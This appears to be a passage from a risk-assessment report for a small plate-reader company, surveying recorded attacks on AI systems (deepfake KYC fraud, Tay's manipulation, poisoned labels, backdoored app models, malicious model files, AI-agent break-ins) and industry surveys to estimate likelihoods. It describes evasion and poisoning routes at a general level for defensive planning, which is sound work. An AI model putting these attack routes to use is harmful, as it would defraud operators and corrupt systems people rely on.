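A man in the United States deceived ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities online, with fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in a wig. He wore the same wig for the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. He used the verified identities to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. The face matcher was arguably correct, since both pictures showed the same man. A more robust face model would not have stopped him, because the system failed by accepting a forged licence.

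MITRE ATLAS also lists as an incident ProKYC, a tool criminals can buy to make forged identity documents and matching selfie videos, for example to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The entry describes how a buyer could use the tool but names no victim. A very similar entry describes only an exercise. Mitchell (2025) explains in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that staff at the biometrics firm iProov used face-swap software and a virtual camera to pass an identity check in a test environment.

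These frauds show that people will attack a vision system when it protects enough money. The Shanghai pair gained the power to issue tax invoices, while a driver who fools a plate reader saves a few pounds, so the frauds are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would attack a system for free parking.

### Covered and copied number plates

The closest equivalents in a car park are much older than machine learning. A driver can cover a plate with tape, mud or a bicycle rack, or fit a copy of a plate from another car of the same model and colour. None of the 47 ATLAS case studies concerns number plates. That is unsurprising for copied plates, because the software reads the false plate correctly, so there is no AI failure to record.

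| Attack | Skill needed | Loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video, Shanghai | Combining tools anyone could buy | $77 million | Ant Group's AI security team reported it; the ATLAS entry gives no more detail |
| Wigs and forged licences, ID.me | Forgery and stolen identities | At least $3.4 million | ID.me and the state agency identified the fraud |
| ProKYC | Using a purchased tool | None recorded | Security researchers identified the tool |
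| Covered plate | None | One fee per visit | A person looks at the picture |
| Copied plate | Getting a plate made | One fee, and a false bill for a stranger | The stranger appeals |

The example company's own appeals are probably a better source on copied plates than any AI database. When a driver says their car was elsewhere, the reviewer can compare the plate in the photograph with the number on the bill. If the numbers match, somebody may have copied the plate. If they differ, the software misread the plate, and the reviewer should look for a sticker or printed rim. Counting both kinds of case each month would take little work, but it would miss wrongly billed drivers who pay without appealing.

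### Poisoning and tampered downloads

None of the 14 incidents is a confirmed poisoning of a vision product, but two concern the poisoning of other systems. In 2016, users of the 4chan forum taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce abuse, partly through a "repeat after me" command. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours. In the other case, somebody flooded VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, with altered copies of one ransomware program. McAfee researchers became suspicious because so many similar files arrived in a short time, all with the same compile time. Both attacks went through channels open to public submissions. The car-park company accepts corrections only from people with an operator login, which makes the attack harder for strangers but not for operators.

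In the following two cases, criminals tampered with AI downloads to control computers or steal files, not to change a model's answers. In 2025, researchers found models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library, that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. Over five days in December 2022, a malicious package reached people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, and copied sensitive files from their machines.

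A company that downloads a plate detector should therefore worry first about the risk to the computer that opens the file. Some model files use the pickle format, and loading one can run any code it contains. The company can choose a format that stores only data, or open the file on an isolated machine.

The exercises show that tampering with a vision model is feasible. In one, researchers extracted the models from Android apps and inserted a small network that detected a trigger and overrode the model's output. They needed several photographs of the trigger and a general image collection, but not the app's training data. They identified 54 vulnerable apps, including some for recognising cash and faces. A real attacker would still have to get the altered app onto victims' phones. For the example company, the equivalent step would be replacing the model file on its cameras or update server.

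### What incident databases count

Other databases are much larger than ATLAS, but their totals include entries that are not attacks. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, according to the 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, first released in 2024), which proposes a standard way to report security incidents. One entry, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (OECD, 2026), records a government agency's warning about future attacks.

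The reports also include demonstrations. For example, the AI Incident Database holds IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the Shanghai fraud under the misleading label "Adversarial Example". Anyone who combines the databases will count that fraud at least twice, and one of the copies will look like evidence of calculated attacks.

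ATLAS has improved on this with a filter, announced by Cunningham (2026), that sorts its attack techniques by maturity. PromptRiskDB lists the rating for physical countermeasures, such as printed patches, as "demonstrated". The supporting case is an exercise in which MITRE's own team used a printed patch to make a commercial face-identification service name the wrong person.

Even a carefully labelled database would be a poor source for estimating the number of attempted attacks per year. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that leads to harm, which excludes failed attempts. They also found that most databases draw on press articles rather than reports from the organisations affected. Journalists cover large attacks, such as a $77 million fraud, but probably not small ones, such as a driver using a sticker to save £5.

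### A month of suspicious web pages

Company logs don't depend on journalists to report attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues used them after searching more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database by keyword and finding only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Researchers examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect people's passwords. Its image models look for signs such as a bank's logo on a page that does not belong to the bank. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs for the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers had to look through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 98% had confused the detector because they were unlike its training data, for instance when a company had a new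 logo.

The 100 pages used these tricks, some of them in combination:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding several forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
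| Masking | 3 |

A phisher can do all of this without knowing anything about the model. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers probably did not use gradient calculations to make the pages, but they did not count how many pages required knowledge of the model and could not rule it out. They write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only pages that made the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed with high confidence, and no analyst would have seen it. A well-calculated adversarial example would probably have done that. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else. The car-park company's review queue has the same limitation.

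Not all 100 pages defeated the product. According to the ATLAS entry on this study, altered logos fooled the model that checks for brand impersonation, but other parts of the system flagged the pages.

### The cost of an attack

Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic explanation for attackers' preference for cheap tricks. An attacker will choose a calculated attack only if it is more profitable than blurring a logo. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious common mark is more expensive than calculating an adversarial example. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when plenty of existing attacks already got past detection.

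A contest from 2021 gives some idea of the labour involved. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned a probability for every attempt. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Final rank | Queries | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not described |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
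| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries but needed deep knowledge of web pages and far more time, although they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. A low query count can therefore make a laborious attack look easy. The contest was also easier than a real attack, because a phisher would not normally see the detector's score.

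Facebook's spam defences, another case study, make attacks harder still. Before any model classifies an image, other layers check whether a program is posting it, whether the account is genuine and whether its behaviour looks normal. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer caught them. If an early layer stops the attempt, the image never reaches the model, and nobody has reason to record an attack on a model.

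The economic argument supports spending first on defenses against stolen logins, copied plates and forged corrections, because these attacks cost little. But the argument depends on prices, and AI agents and ready-made patterns have made the engineering, the expensive part of Berlin, much cheaper since 2022.

### The argument over missing evidence

People who want to spend the budget on defending against simple attacks can point to a failed prediction by the research firm Gartner. In 2020, it forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. No database measures that share, but the handful of recorded cases doesn't support the forecast. In September 2026, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, still found relatively few documented incidents. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing,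 stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. Part of their evidence is the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which the ATLAS entry on phishing pages also draws on, so the three sources are not independent.

Public records may undercount attacks, because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary error and firms have little reason to publish the ones they recognise. Some attacks stay hidden for a long time. Intruders exploited exposed installations of Ray, a program for running AI work on many computers, for at least seven months before researchers at the security firm Oligo reported the attacks. Practitioners have also described incidents to researchers anonymously.

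Poisoning is particularly easy to miss, because months can pass between the tampering and its effects. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but that these may expire before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. If a car-park operator submitted false corrections in January and the company noticed in September, the company would need the January logs to trace the corrections to that operator.

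Both sides have a point, but the possibility of hidden attacks can't by itself justify a high estimate of the attack rate. The record could be empty even if attacks were common, but it would also be empty if there were none. This uncertainty justifies a wider range for the attack rate and some spending on detection. Pustozerova and colleagues take the sensible middle position that sophisticated attacks are currently rare but could do enough harm to justify protecting against them in advance.

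### What a count of zero can support

The company can calculate how much an empty record tells it. If λ is again the yearly rate of successful attacks and the company recognises a share *d* of them, the chance that it sees none in *T* years is e^(−λdT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the rate:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{d\,T}\approx\frac{3}{d\,T}$$

| Share of attacks recognised | 95% upper limit after one year with none seen |
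|---|---|
| 100% | 3 a year |
| 10% | 30 a year |
| 1% | 300 a year |
| 0% | No limit |

Even poor detection is informative about fee-dodging, because 300 successful attacks a year at £5 a stay would cost only £1,500. The same count of recorded attacks is almost useless for assessing rare and expensive attacks. If a poisoned model would cost £50,000, an upper limit of three attacks a year still allows a yearly loss of £150,000, even with perfect detection.

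Public databases cover many more companies, but *d* is smaller for them. Suppose that firms notice 20% of poisonings, recognise half of those as deliberate and report a tenth of the ones they recognise, and that half of the reports reach a database. Then *d* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. If no case were recorded among 1,000 similar companies in a year, the upper limit would be 0.6 poisonings per company per year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

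Because this conclusion depends on *d*, the company should measure it. A manager could stage 20 attacks without warning the staff, such as cars with printed rims or harmless false corrections in a test batch. If the staff noticed two, the best estimate of *d* would be 10%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 32%. Better detection would stop some attacks and make future years without recorded attacks more informative.

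### More break-ins with AI tools in 2026

A count of attacks also describes only the past and can quickly go out of date, as events in late 2026 showed. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing record numbers of security updates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), he again reported no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that there had been such a rise since September.

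The attackers use AI agents with software built for authorised security testing. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that the agents exploit no new kinds of weakness. They work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so within minutes they can find a forgotten key or an unprotected API (a connection through which programs use a service). Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks took services offline and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

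For a vision product, this makes some routes easier and leaves others alone:

| Route | What an intruder could do | Effect of the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and staff accounts | Submit false corrections or cancel charges | Easier to find and use exposed logins |
| Servers and APIs | Send the plate reader thousands of queries, or take it offline | Easier to find unprotected services |
| Data stores and code repositories | Alter training pictures, replace the model file or copy it | Easier to find exposed keys and bad settings |
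| A car in front of a camera | Show a printed rim or a copied plate | No direct effect |

An intruder who copies the model file could still profit indirectly by using it to calculate a white-box adversarial pattern and selling the pattern to drivers.

Clearview AI, which makes face-recognition software for police, had the kind of weakness these tools check for. In 2020, a researcher found that anyone could register an account on its private code repository, which contained keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. This is the vision case that MITRE ATLAS labels an incident although the intruders were researchers. They did not alter the training data, but according to ATLAS, a malicious visitor with the same access could have made the model misclassify whatever they chose.

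Poisoning may not rise in proportion to break-ins. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. In the recorded break-ins to AI infrastructure, intruders mostly sought computing power, data or control of the machine. An intruder who reaches the car-park company's server may be more interested in its payment records than in changing how its system reads an 8.

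The company can reflect this in its attack tree by raising the probabilities of only the steps that have become easier. Suppose it had estimated a 2% yearly chance that a stranger would get into an operator account, and a 5% chance that such an intruder would submit false corrections. Tripling only the first figure raises the chance of poisoning by this route from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The tripling is a guess, because the phrase "marked rise" comes without a number. The chance that an intruder uses the same account to steal data or shut the service down also rises, and that may be the better reason to protect it. According to Martin, the NCSC believes that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also finds the current tools noisy and easy to detect, so alerts for unusual logins should work well for now, though future tools may be quieter.

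## Surveys and interviews: outside access, staffing and suppliers

Anonymous surveys can reveal a few of the attacks that are missing from incident databases because the companies that noticed them kept quiet. Surveys can also estimate how many companies leave attackers a way in, and interviews can show why it stays open. Both methods are limited to what people noticed and understood.

### Attacks that practitioners have seen

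In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with AI and asked whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened.

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
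| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The 17.3% is therefore a poor estimate of attacks on models. Only five people, or 3.6%, described evasion or poisoning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion replies concerned self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning replies said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, which is the clearest case in the survey, employees who labeled training data at a partner firm felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

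The figure falls to 2.2% without the two doubtful cases and rises to 10% if all nine unclear replies described attacks on models. Up to 35 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience, who would have had little chance to see an attack.

These percentages are not yearly rates, because the question had no time limit. If respondents had an average of four years in which they could have seen an attack, 3.6% would be about 0.9% a year, but nobody knows the real average. Only 5.7% of respondents gave computer vision as their organisation's field, so the survey provides very little evidence about that field in particular.

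Before naming any attack, the researchers asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work. They classified 35 of the answers as ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access, and 21 as attacks on models.

### Company size and the five cases

Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between company size and exposure to attacks, but their survey is too small to show that a firm of 25 people faces the same risk as a firm of 2,500.

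About 31 of the 139 respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 50 staff, so if size made no difference, roughly one of the five evasion and poisoning cases would have come from this group. With five cases, at least four would have to come from small firms before a standard test could rule out chance. If small firms suffered such attacks at three times the rate of larger ones, that would happen only about one time in seven.

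The researchers ran their test on all 24 reports of a circumvention, including the data breaches, rather than on those five cases. Even with this larger sample, a simple comparison between small and larger firms would detect a doubled rate only about a third of the time.

Differences in detection could also hide an effect. If small firms suffered twice as many attacks as larger firms but noticed half as large a share of them, both groups would report the same number. Detection also complicates the finding that organisations with more experience of circumventions had more protections in place. Attacks may prompt companies to spend money on protection, or well-protected companies may notice more attacks.

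The company should therefore leave its size out of the likelihood estimate. It can learn more from factors that are often related to size, such as who can access the training data and whether anyone checks it.

### What outsiders can reach

A year later, much the same team surveyed 271 practitioners about what an outsider would be able to do (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). The survey ran from April to July 2023, and 34% of respondents worked in firms with fewer than 50 staff.

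| Situation | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% | 18 |
| Outsiders can reach the training data and also send inputs, as most backdoors require | 4.7% | 13 |
| Outsiders can inspect the model and send inputs, as white-box evasion requires | 4.1% | 11 |
| Outsiders can send inputs, as black-box evasion requires | 34.6% | 94 |
| The company fine-tunes a model from a third party | 48.1% | 130 |

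These shares are probably a little low, because the total includes unanswered questions and a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main access questions. Even so, the conditions for black-box evasion were about eight times as common as those for white-box evasion, which is another reason not to apply white-box success rates to ordinary customers.

Respondents tended to allow outsiders either few or no queries, or an unlimited number. About 16% allowed some queries but fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 black-box attacks in the researchers' comparison needed. A company with no limit can rule out many of these attacks by setting one.

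The car-park company has to be careful with the survey's 6.6% because it would not include site operators who log in to correct plates, and they have the most direct way to poison the company's model. Grosse and colleagues did not count employees or clients as outsiders, and respondents could describe their data as "under access control" instead of open to third parties.

The question about queries also suits a model behind a website better than one behind a camera. An engineer at a plate-reader firm might well answer that outsiders cannot query the model, although every driver who arrives gives it an input. The 34.6% figure is therefore probably too low for products that watch a public place.

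The company can find out who has access to its data by listing the accounts, files and cameras, so it does not need an industry average. Such averages are more useful to an insurer or a large customer that has to judge many small firms without inspecting each one.

Size again showed no significant link with access. This time the researchers ran 56 tests and used a much stricter significance threshold to account for this, so they would probably have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.2.

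### How much training data an attacker can alter

Grosse and colleagues also compared their respondents' answers with the assumptions in published attacks. They took 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review. In 13, the researchers altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more.

It is fairer to compare those figures with the share of each respondent's training data that came from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. The 6.6% is a share of respondents, so it isn't directly comparable. About 30% of respondents took no data from public sources, and 20% took less than a tenth. At most 11% took between 10 and 30%, the range that most of the papers had studied.

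The example company's corrections show why the assumption matters. If a monthly batch of 5,000 corrections came evenly from the 120 car parks, each site would supply about 42, or 0.8% of the batch. An attacker would need the operators of 12 car parks to cooperate to alter 10% of the batch, which would be an even smaller share of the whole training set. One dishonest operator therefore could not carry out the attack that most of those papers describe.

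This is reassuring about attacks meant to make the model worse in general, the main subject of the 16 papers, but less so about attacks meant to cause one chosen error. In the same review, the attacks in 12 of the 32 backdoor papers altered less than 10% of the data, and the web-poisoning experiment by Carlini and colleagues changed a chosen answer by poisoning a tiny fraction of 1% of the data.

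### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newer surveys are either much smaller or much more general. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But the researchers ran six such tests, and neither of the two links with security would remain significant after the usual correction for that many tests. The result is more believable because the 2022 survey of 139 people also found more concern among those who knew about the subject.

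The best recent figures on small firms concern ordinary cyber security. They come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Researchers collected the answers between August and December 2025. A company with 25 staff belongs in the survey's "small" column.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10 to 49) | Medium (50 to 249) | Large (250 or more) |
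|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Larger businesses report more attacks. They may attract more, or they may have more people and software to detect them. The survey covers only attacks that a business identified and was willing to report, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the lower figure for small firms is weak evidence that they are attacked less often.

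DSIT and the Home Office found that about 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of that group had any practices for managing the security risks. Among small businesses, the share that carried out a cyber-security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a continuity plan that covered cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. These findings predate the rise in AI-assisted break-ins that the NCSC reported in late 2026.

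Specialists have turned to other problems, such as deterring hostile states, controlling AI agents and protecting the most advanced models from theft. These are among the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. The paper contains little about products like parking cameras, but its observation that cost and limited staff can delay the use of an existing fix does apply to a company that makes them.

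There is more evidence than in 2023 that small firms neglect ordinary precautions, but hardly any new evidence on how many vision products an outsider can access or poison.

### How far to trust the answers

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack on their AI systems. This could have been the survey's most useful question, because good answers would have given an estimate of *d*, the share of attacks that a company recognises. But the answers formed a bell curve centred on 50, and the researchers concluded that the replies contained too little information to use.

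People also worry about attacks that do not exist. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Others confused accidents with attacks. One described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" and then explained that a badly configured filter had caused it.

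*Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) reports that 23% of the organisations surveyed had a security incident in the past year, and treats this as contradicting how well protected the respondents felt. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the confident firms and the firms with incidents could be different ones. Even so, a manager's feeling of safety should not go into a risk register as evidence.

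The researchers calculate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the sample of 271, which accounts only for random sampling error. All the respondents were volunteers who answered in English, and most worked in Europe or North America. People interested in AI security are more likely to volunteer, and they may also work for more careful companies.

### How a company's organisation changes its risk

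Interviews are better for finding out why a company stays exposed. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, ten of them small or medium-sized. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers found on a freelancing website. Both samples are small and include few people who worked with images, so they are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

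The table gives a judgment on nine features of a company. "Likelihood" includes both the chance that somebody tries an attack and the chance that it works.

| Feature of the company | What it mainly changes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns model security | Likelihood and detection | Good that it happens, weak on its effect |
| Missing expertise | Likelihood and detection | Good that it is common, weak on its effect |
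| Reliance on suppliers and downloaded models | Likelihood and impact | Good on how common it is, weak on resulting harm |
| Outsourced labelling | Likelihood of poisoning, and detection | One reported case |
| Access by customers and former staff | Likelihood | Indirect |
| Retraining without review | Likelihood of poisoning, and detection | A few interviews |
| No monitoring for attacks | Detection, and impact through delay | Interviews, supported by arithmetic |
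| Small cash reserves | Impact | Reasoning only |
| One large customer | Impact, and sometimes likelihood | Reasoning only |

### Ownership and expertise

All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of AI systems mattered to their business. Only six were ready to assign staff to it, and all six were large organisations or government bodies. Three years later, Mink and colleagues found that just one of their 21 participants had a dedicated team for attacks on models. Others assumed that the security staff, the IT department or the company's owner would deal with it, and one said, "It's not my problem, actually." When everybody assumes this, nobody builds the protection or investigates an odd result.

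Mink and colleagues found that data collectors, model trainers and security staff often worked apart and did not know what the others did. A company of 25 has an advantage because one engineer may do two of these jobs and sit next to the person who does the third. But if that engineer resigns, the company may lose both its model builder and its only security expert.

Several studies have found a lack of expertise. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the attacks. Nearly half of the participants in the 2023 interviews had not heard of the subject. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important and 24% had heard of none of the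 attacks on a list that included evasion and poisoning.

Misunderstanding an attack can be as harmful as not knowing about it. One of Mink's participants worked for a firm that let outsiders send inputs to its models. The participant believed that an attacker would have to break into the firm's servers before using adversarial examples, and so saw little to worry about. A plate-reader company that made this mistake would overlook the risk that drivers could fool its product with a printed rim around the plate.

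In or before 2023, a defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that proper protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals". AI agents can now do much of the programming involved in testing a model, but a small company still needs somebody who knows what to ask for and has time to act on the result.

Companies without expertise may also worry about the wrong attack. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt each organisation most, ten chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one is wrong.) A company that sells cameras has no reason to copy this ranking. The researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because these organisations had no cars or drones, and that poisoning ranked high because of the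 publicity about Tay, Microsoft's chatbot.

### Suppliers and downloaded models

Many small companies assume that their suppliers already protect against adversarial and poisoning attacks. Security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected popular machine-learning toolkits to resist these attacks because large firms had published the toolkits. Ten of the 28 organisations in their study used machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models.

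The same assumption is riskier for a model downloaded for free. Nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tuned somebody else's model, which could contain a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning. Only 22% of small UK businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and a plate detector from a public model library may not even appear on the list of suppliers, since it came without a contract or invoice.

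Depending on suppliers raises the impact of an attack because one bad file reaches all 120 car parks. It could raise or lower the likelihood. A good supplier employs security staff that a firm of 25 cannot afford, and several of Mink's participants said they would look for protections built into the libraries or cloud services they already used. But a popular model is a more attractive target, because an attacker who corrupts it reaches thousands of users. No survey here compares companies that depend on suppliers with those that do not, so the company should judge its own suppliers by checking who publishes the file, whether it has a published hash, and who would answer if something went wrong.

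### Labellers, customers and former staff

The labelling sabotage in the 2022 survey comes from a single anonymous report, but the example company's situation is very similar. The site operators who correct misread plates are in effect its labellers, and some of them may do work that better plate readers would replace, which could give them a grievance. They already have a login, and they could pass off a false correction as a typing mistake.

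The company can test for careless or general sabotage by giving each operator some pictures whose correct labels it already knows. If an operator falsifies a tenth of all labels at random, there is an 88% chance that a set of 20 test pictures will include at least one false label (1 − 0.9²⁰). This method would miss an operator who labels everything honestly except a friend's car. To catch that, the company could send a sample of corrections from each site to a second person at a different site.

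Customers' accounts also need protection against stolen logins. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 73% of UK businesses restrict administrator rights, but only 47% use two-factor authentication (a second login step) and 30% monitor what users do. These figures cover businesses' own systems in general and don't measure how many would let a customer's account alter training data.

Closing a departing engineer's account does not remove a copy of the model from a laptop at home. After several monthly updates, the copy differs slightly from the model in the cameras, so any attack built on it would be a transfer attack, though from a very good substitute. If the company suspects that somebody took a copy, retraining from a different public detector would probably help more than another month of fine-tuning.

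These surveys contain no direct evidence on attacks by former staff. The evidence for ordinary precautions in general is stronger. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from not following established security and privacy practices. They suggest that controlling access may provide some protection against direct attacks on AI.

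### Retraining and monitoring

Monthly retraining is safer if somebody reviews the data first. Several people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed treated data from clients as internal and therefore safe, without knowing whether anyone had checked it. One said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train." In the 2022 survey, by contrast, five respondents considered poisoning irrelevant to them because people in their organisation reviewed the data. Nobody has measured how much poisoning such a review stops. It must depend on what the reviewer looks at, since a person who glances at 50 correct-looking plates will not notice a small yellow square on each bumper.

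As part of the review at the example company, an engineer could run the old and new models on the same stored pictures and list every plate they read differently. A few differences spread over many sites are normal. A cluster from one site, or a group of different cars that the new model reads as the same exempt plate, would justify holding back the update.

Detecting attacks after release depends on monitoring, but none of Mink's 21 participants monitored a model for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, and one compared current data with data from a month earlier. Others relied on clients to report errors. In a car park, complaints would miss many errors because, although people who are wrongly billed may appeal, drivers who park free have no reason to report it.

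The loss from a poisoned model grows until someone notices the problem, so the company should record in its risk register how long it assumes discovery will take and its reason for that assumption.

### Cash reserves and large customers

Most reported breaches cost small firms very little. In the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the top 5% of cases among micro and small businesses cost £4,000 or more. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, and phishing was by far the most common attack, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of replacing a corrupted model at 120 sites and refunding false bills.

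Whether the company survives such a cost depends on its cash reserves. A firm with £400,000 in the bank can absorb a £60,000 loss, but the same loss may close one with £40,000. Refunds are also due at once, while customers may take months to pay their invoices. Insurance can cover part of the loss, and 55% of small UK businesses have some form of cyber insurance. The company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers bills sent to the wrong people because of an adversarial or poisoning attack on the model, since such an attack can happen without anyone breaking into a computer.

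Relying on one customer concentrates the damage in a similar way. Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of leaving after a publicised attack. The expected loss is 10% of revenue, however many customers there are. If one customer brings in half the revenue, there is at least a 10% chance of losing half or more. With 20 equal customers who decide independently, that chance is less than one in 100,000. Real customers talk to each other and read the same news, so the true difference is smaller, but it is still a good reason to record the largest customer's share of revenue beside the impact rating.

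A large customer may also control much of the training data. If a single firm runs 60 of the 120 car parks, its staff supply about half of the corrections. An attacker could then alter 10% of a monthly batch with one area manager's login, instead of needing the help of 12 separate operators.

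## A worked assessment for a 25-person company

All the inputs for the example company are round figures chosen to illustrate the method. A real company would replace each of them with its own. Amounts are in euros.

### Scope and threats

The assessment covers one year of the number-plate product, including the cameras at 120 car parks, the two models that find and read plates, the monthly retraining, and the operator and administrator accounts. The models run on the company's own server, so someone who steals a camera does not get a copy of them.

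The company considers four threats:

- A driver avoids paying by altering what the camera sees, with anything from tape to a calculated rim. The driver can change the car but has no access to the model.
- A site operator, or somebody using that operator's login, submits false corrections so that the next model misreads certain plates.
- A stranger hides malicious code in a model file that the company downloads.
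- An intruder steals an administrator's password and uses it to cancel charges, copy customers' data or shut the service down.

The malicious file and the stolen password are on the list, even though neither involves fooling a model, because they threaten the same product and protection against them comes out of the same budget.

### The inputs

A rough estimate comes before any testing, because it shows which tests are worth paying for.

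| Input | Illustrative value | Evidence that would inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays a year | 17.52 million (120 × 400 × 365) | The company's own logs |
| Evasion attempts | 1 stay in 20,000, or 876 a year | Appeals, the review queue, a sample of stored photographs |
| Attempts that fool the camera | 0.5 | Laboratory experiments, then the company's own trials |
| Of those, the share that reviewers miss | 0.2 | Staged attempts that the reviewers do not know about |
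| Loss per successful evasion | €15 | Accounts: the fee and some staff time |
| Chance of attempted poisoning in a year | 0.02 | Surveys, interviews and a list of who has access |
| Chance that the attempt works | 0.2 | An exercise with planted false labels |
| Loss from a poisoned model | €150,000 | Quotes for site visits, refunds, contract values |
| Chance of malicious code in a year | 0.01 | Incident records and scans of public model libraries |
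| Loss from malicious code | €300,000 | Quotes for rebuilding systems, insurers' claims data |
| Chance of a stolen administrator password in a year | 0.05 | Surveys of ordinary cyber crime, login records |
| Loss from a stolen password | €200,000 | As for malicious code |

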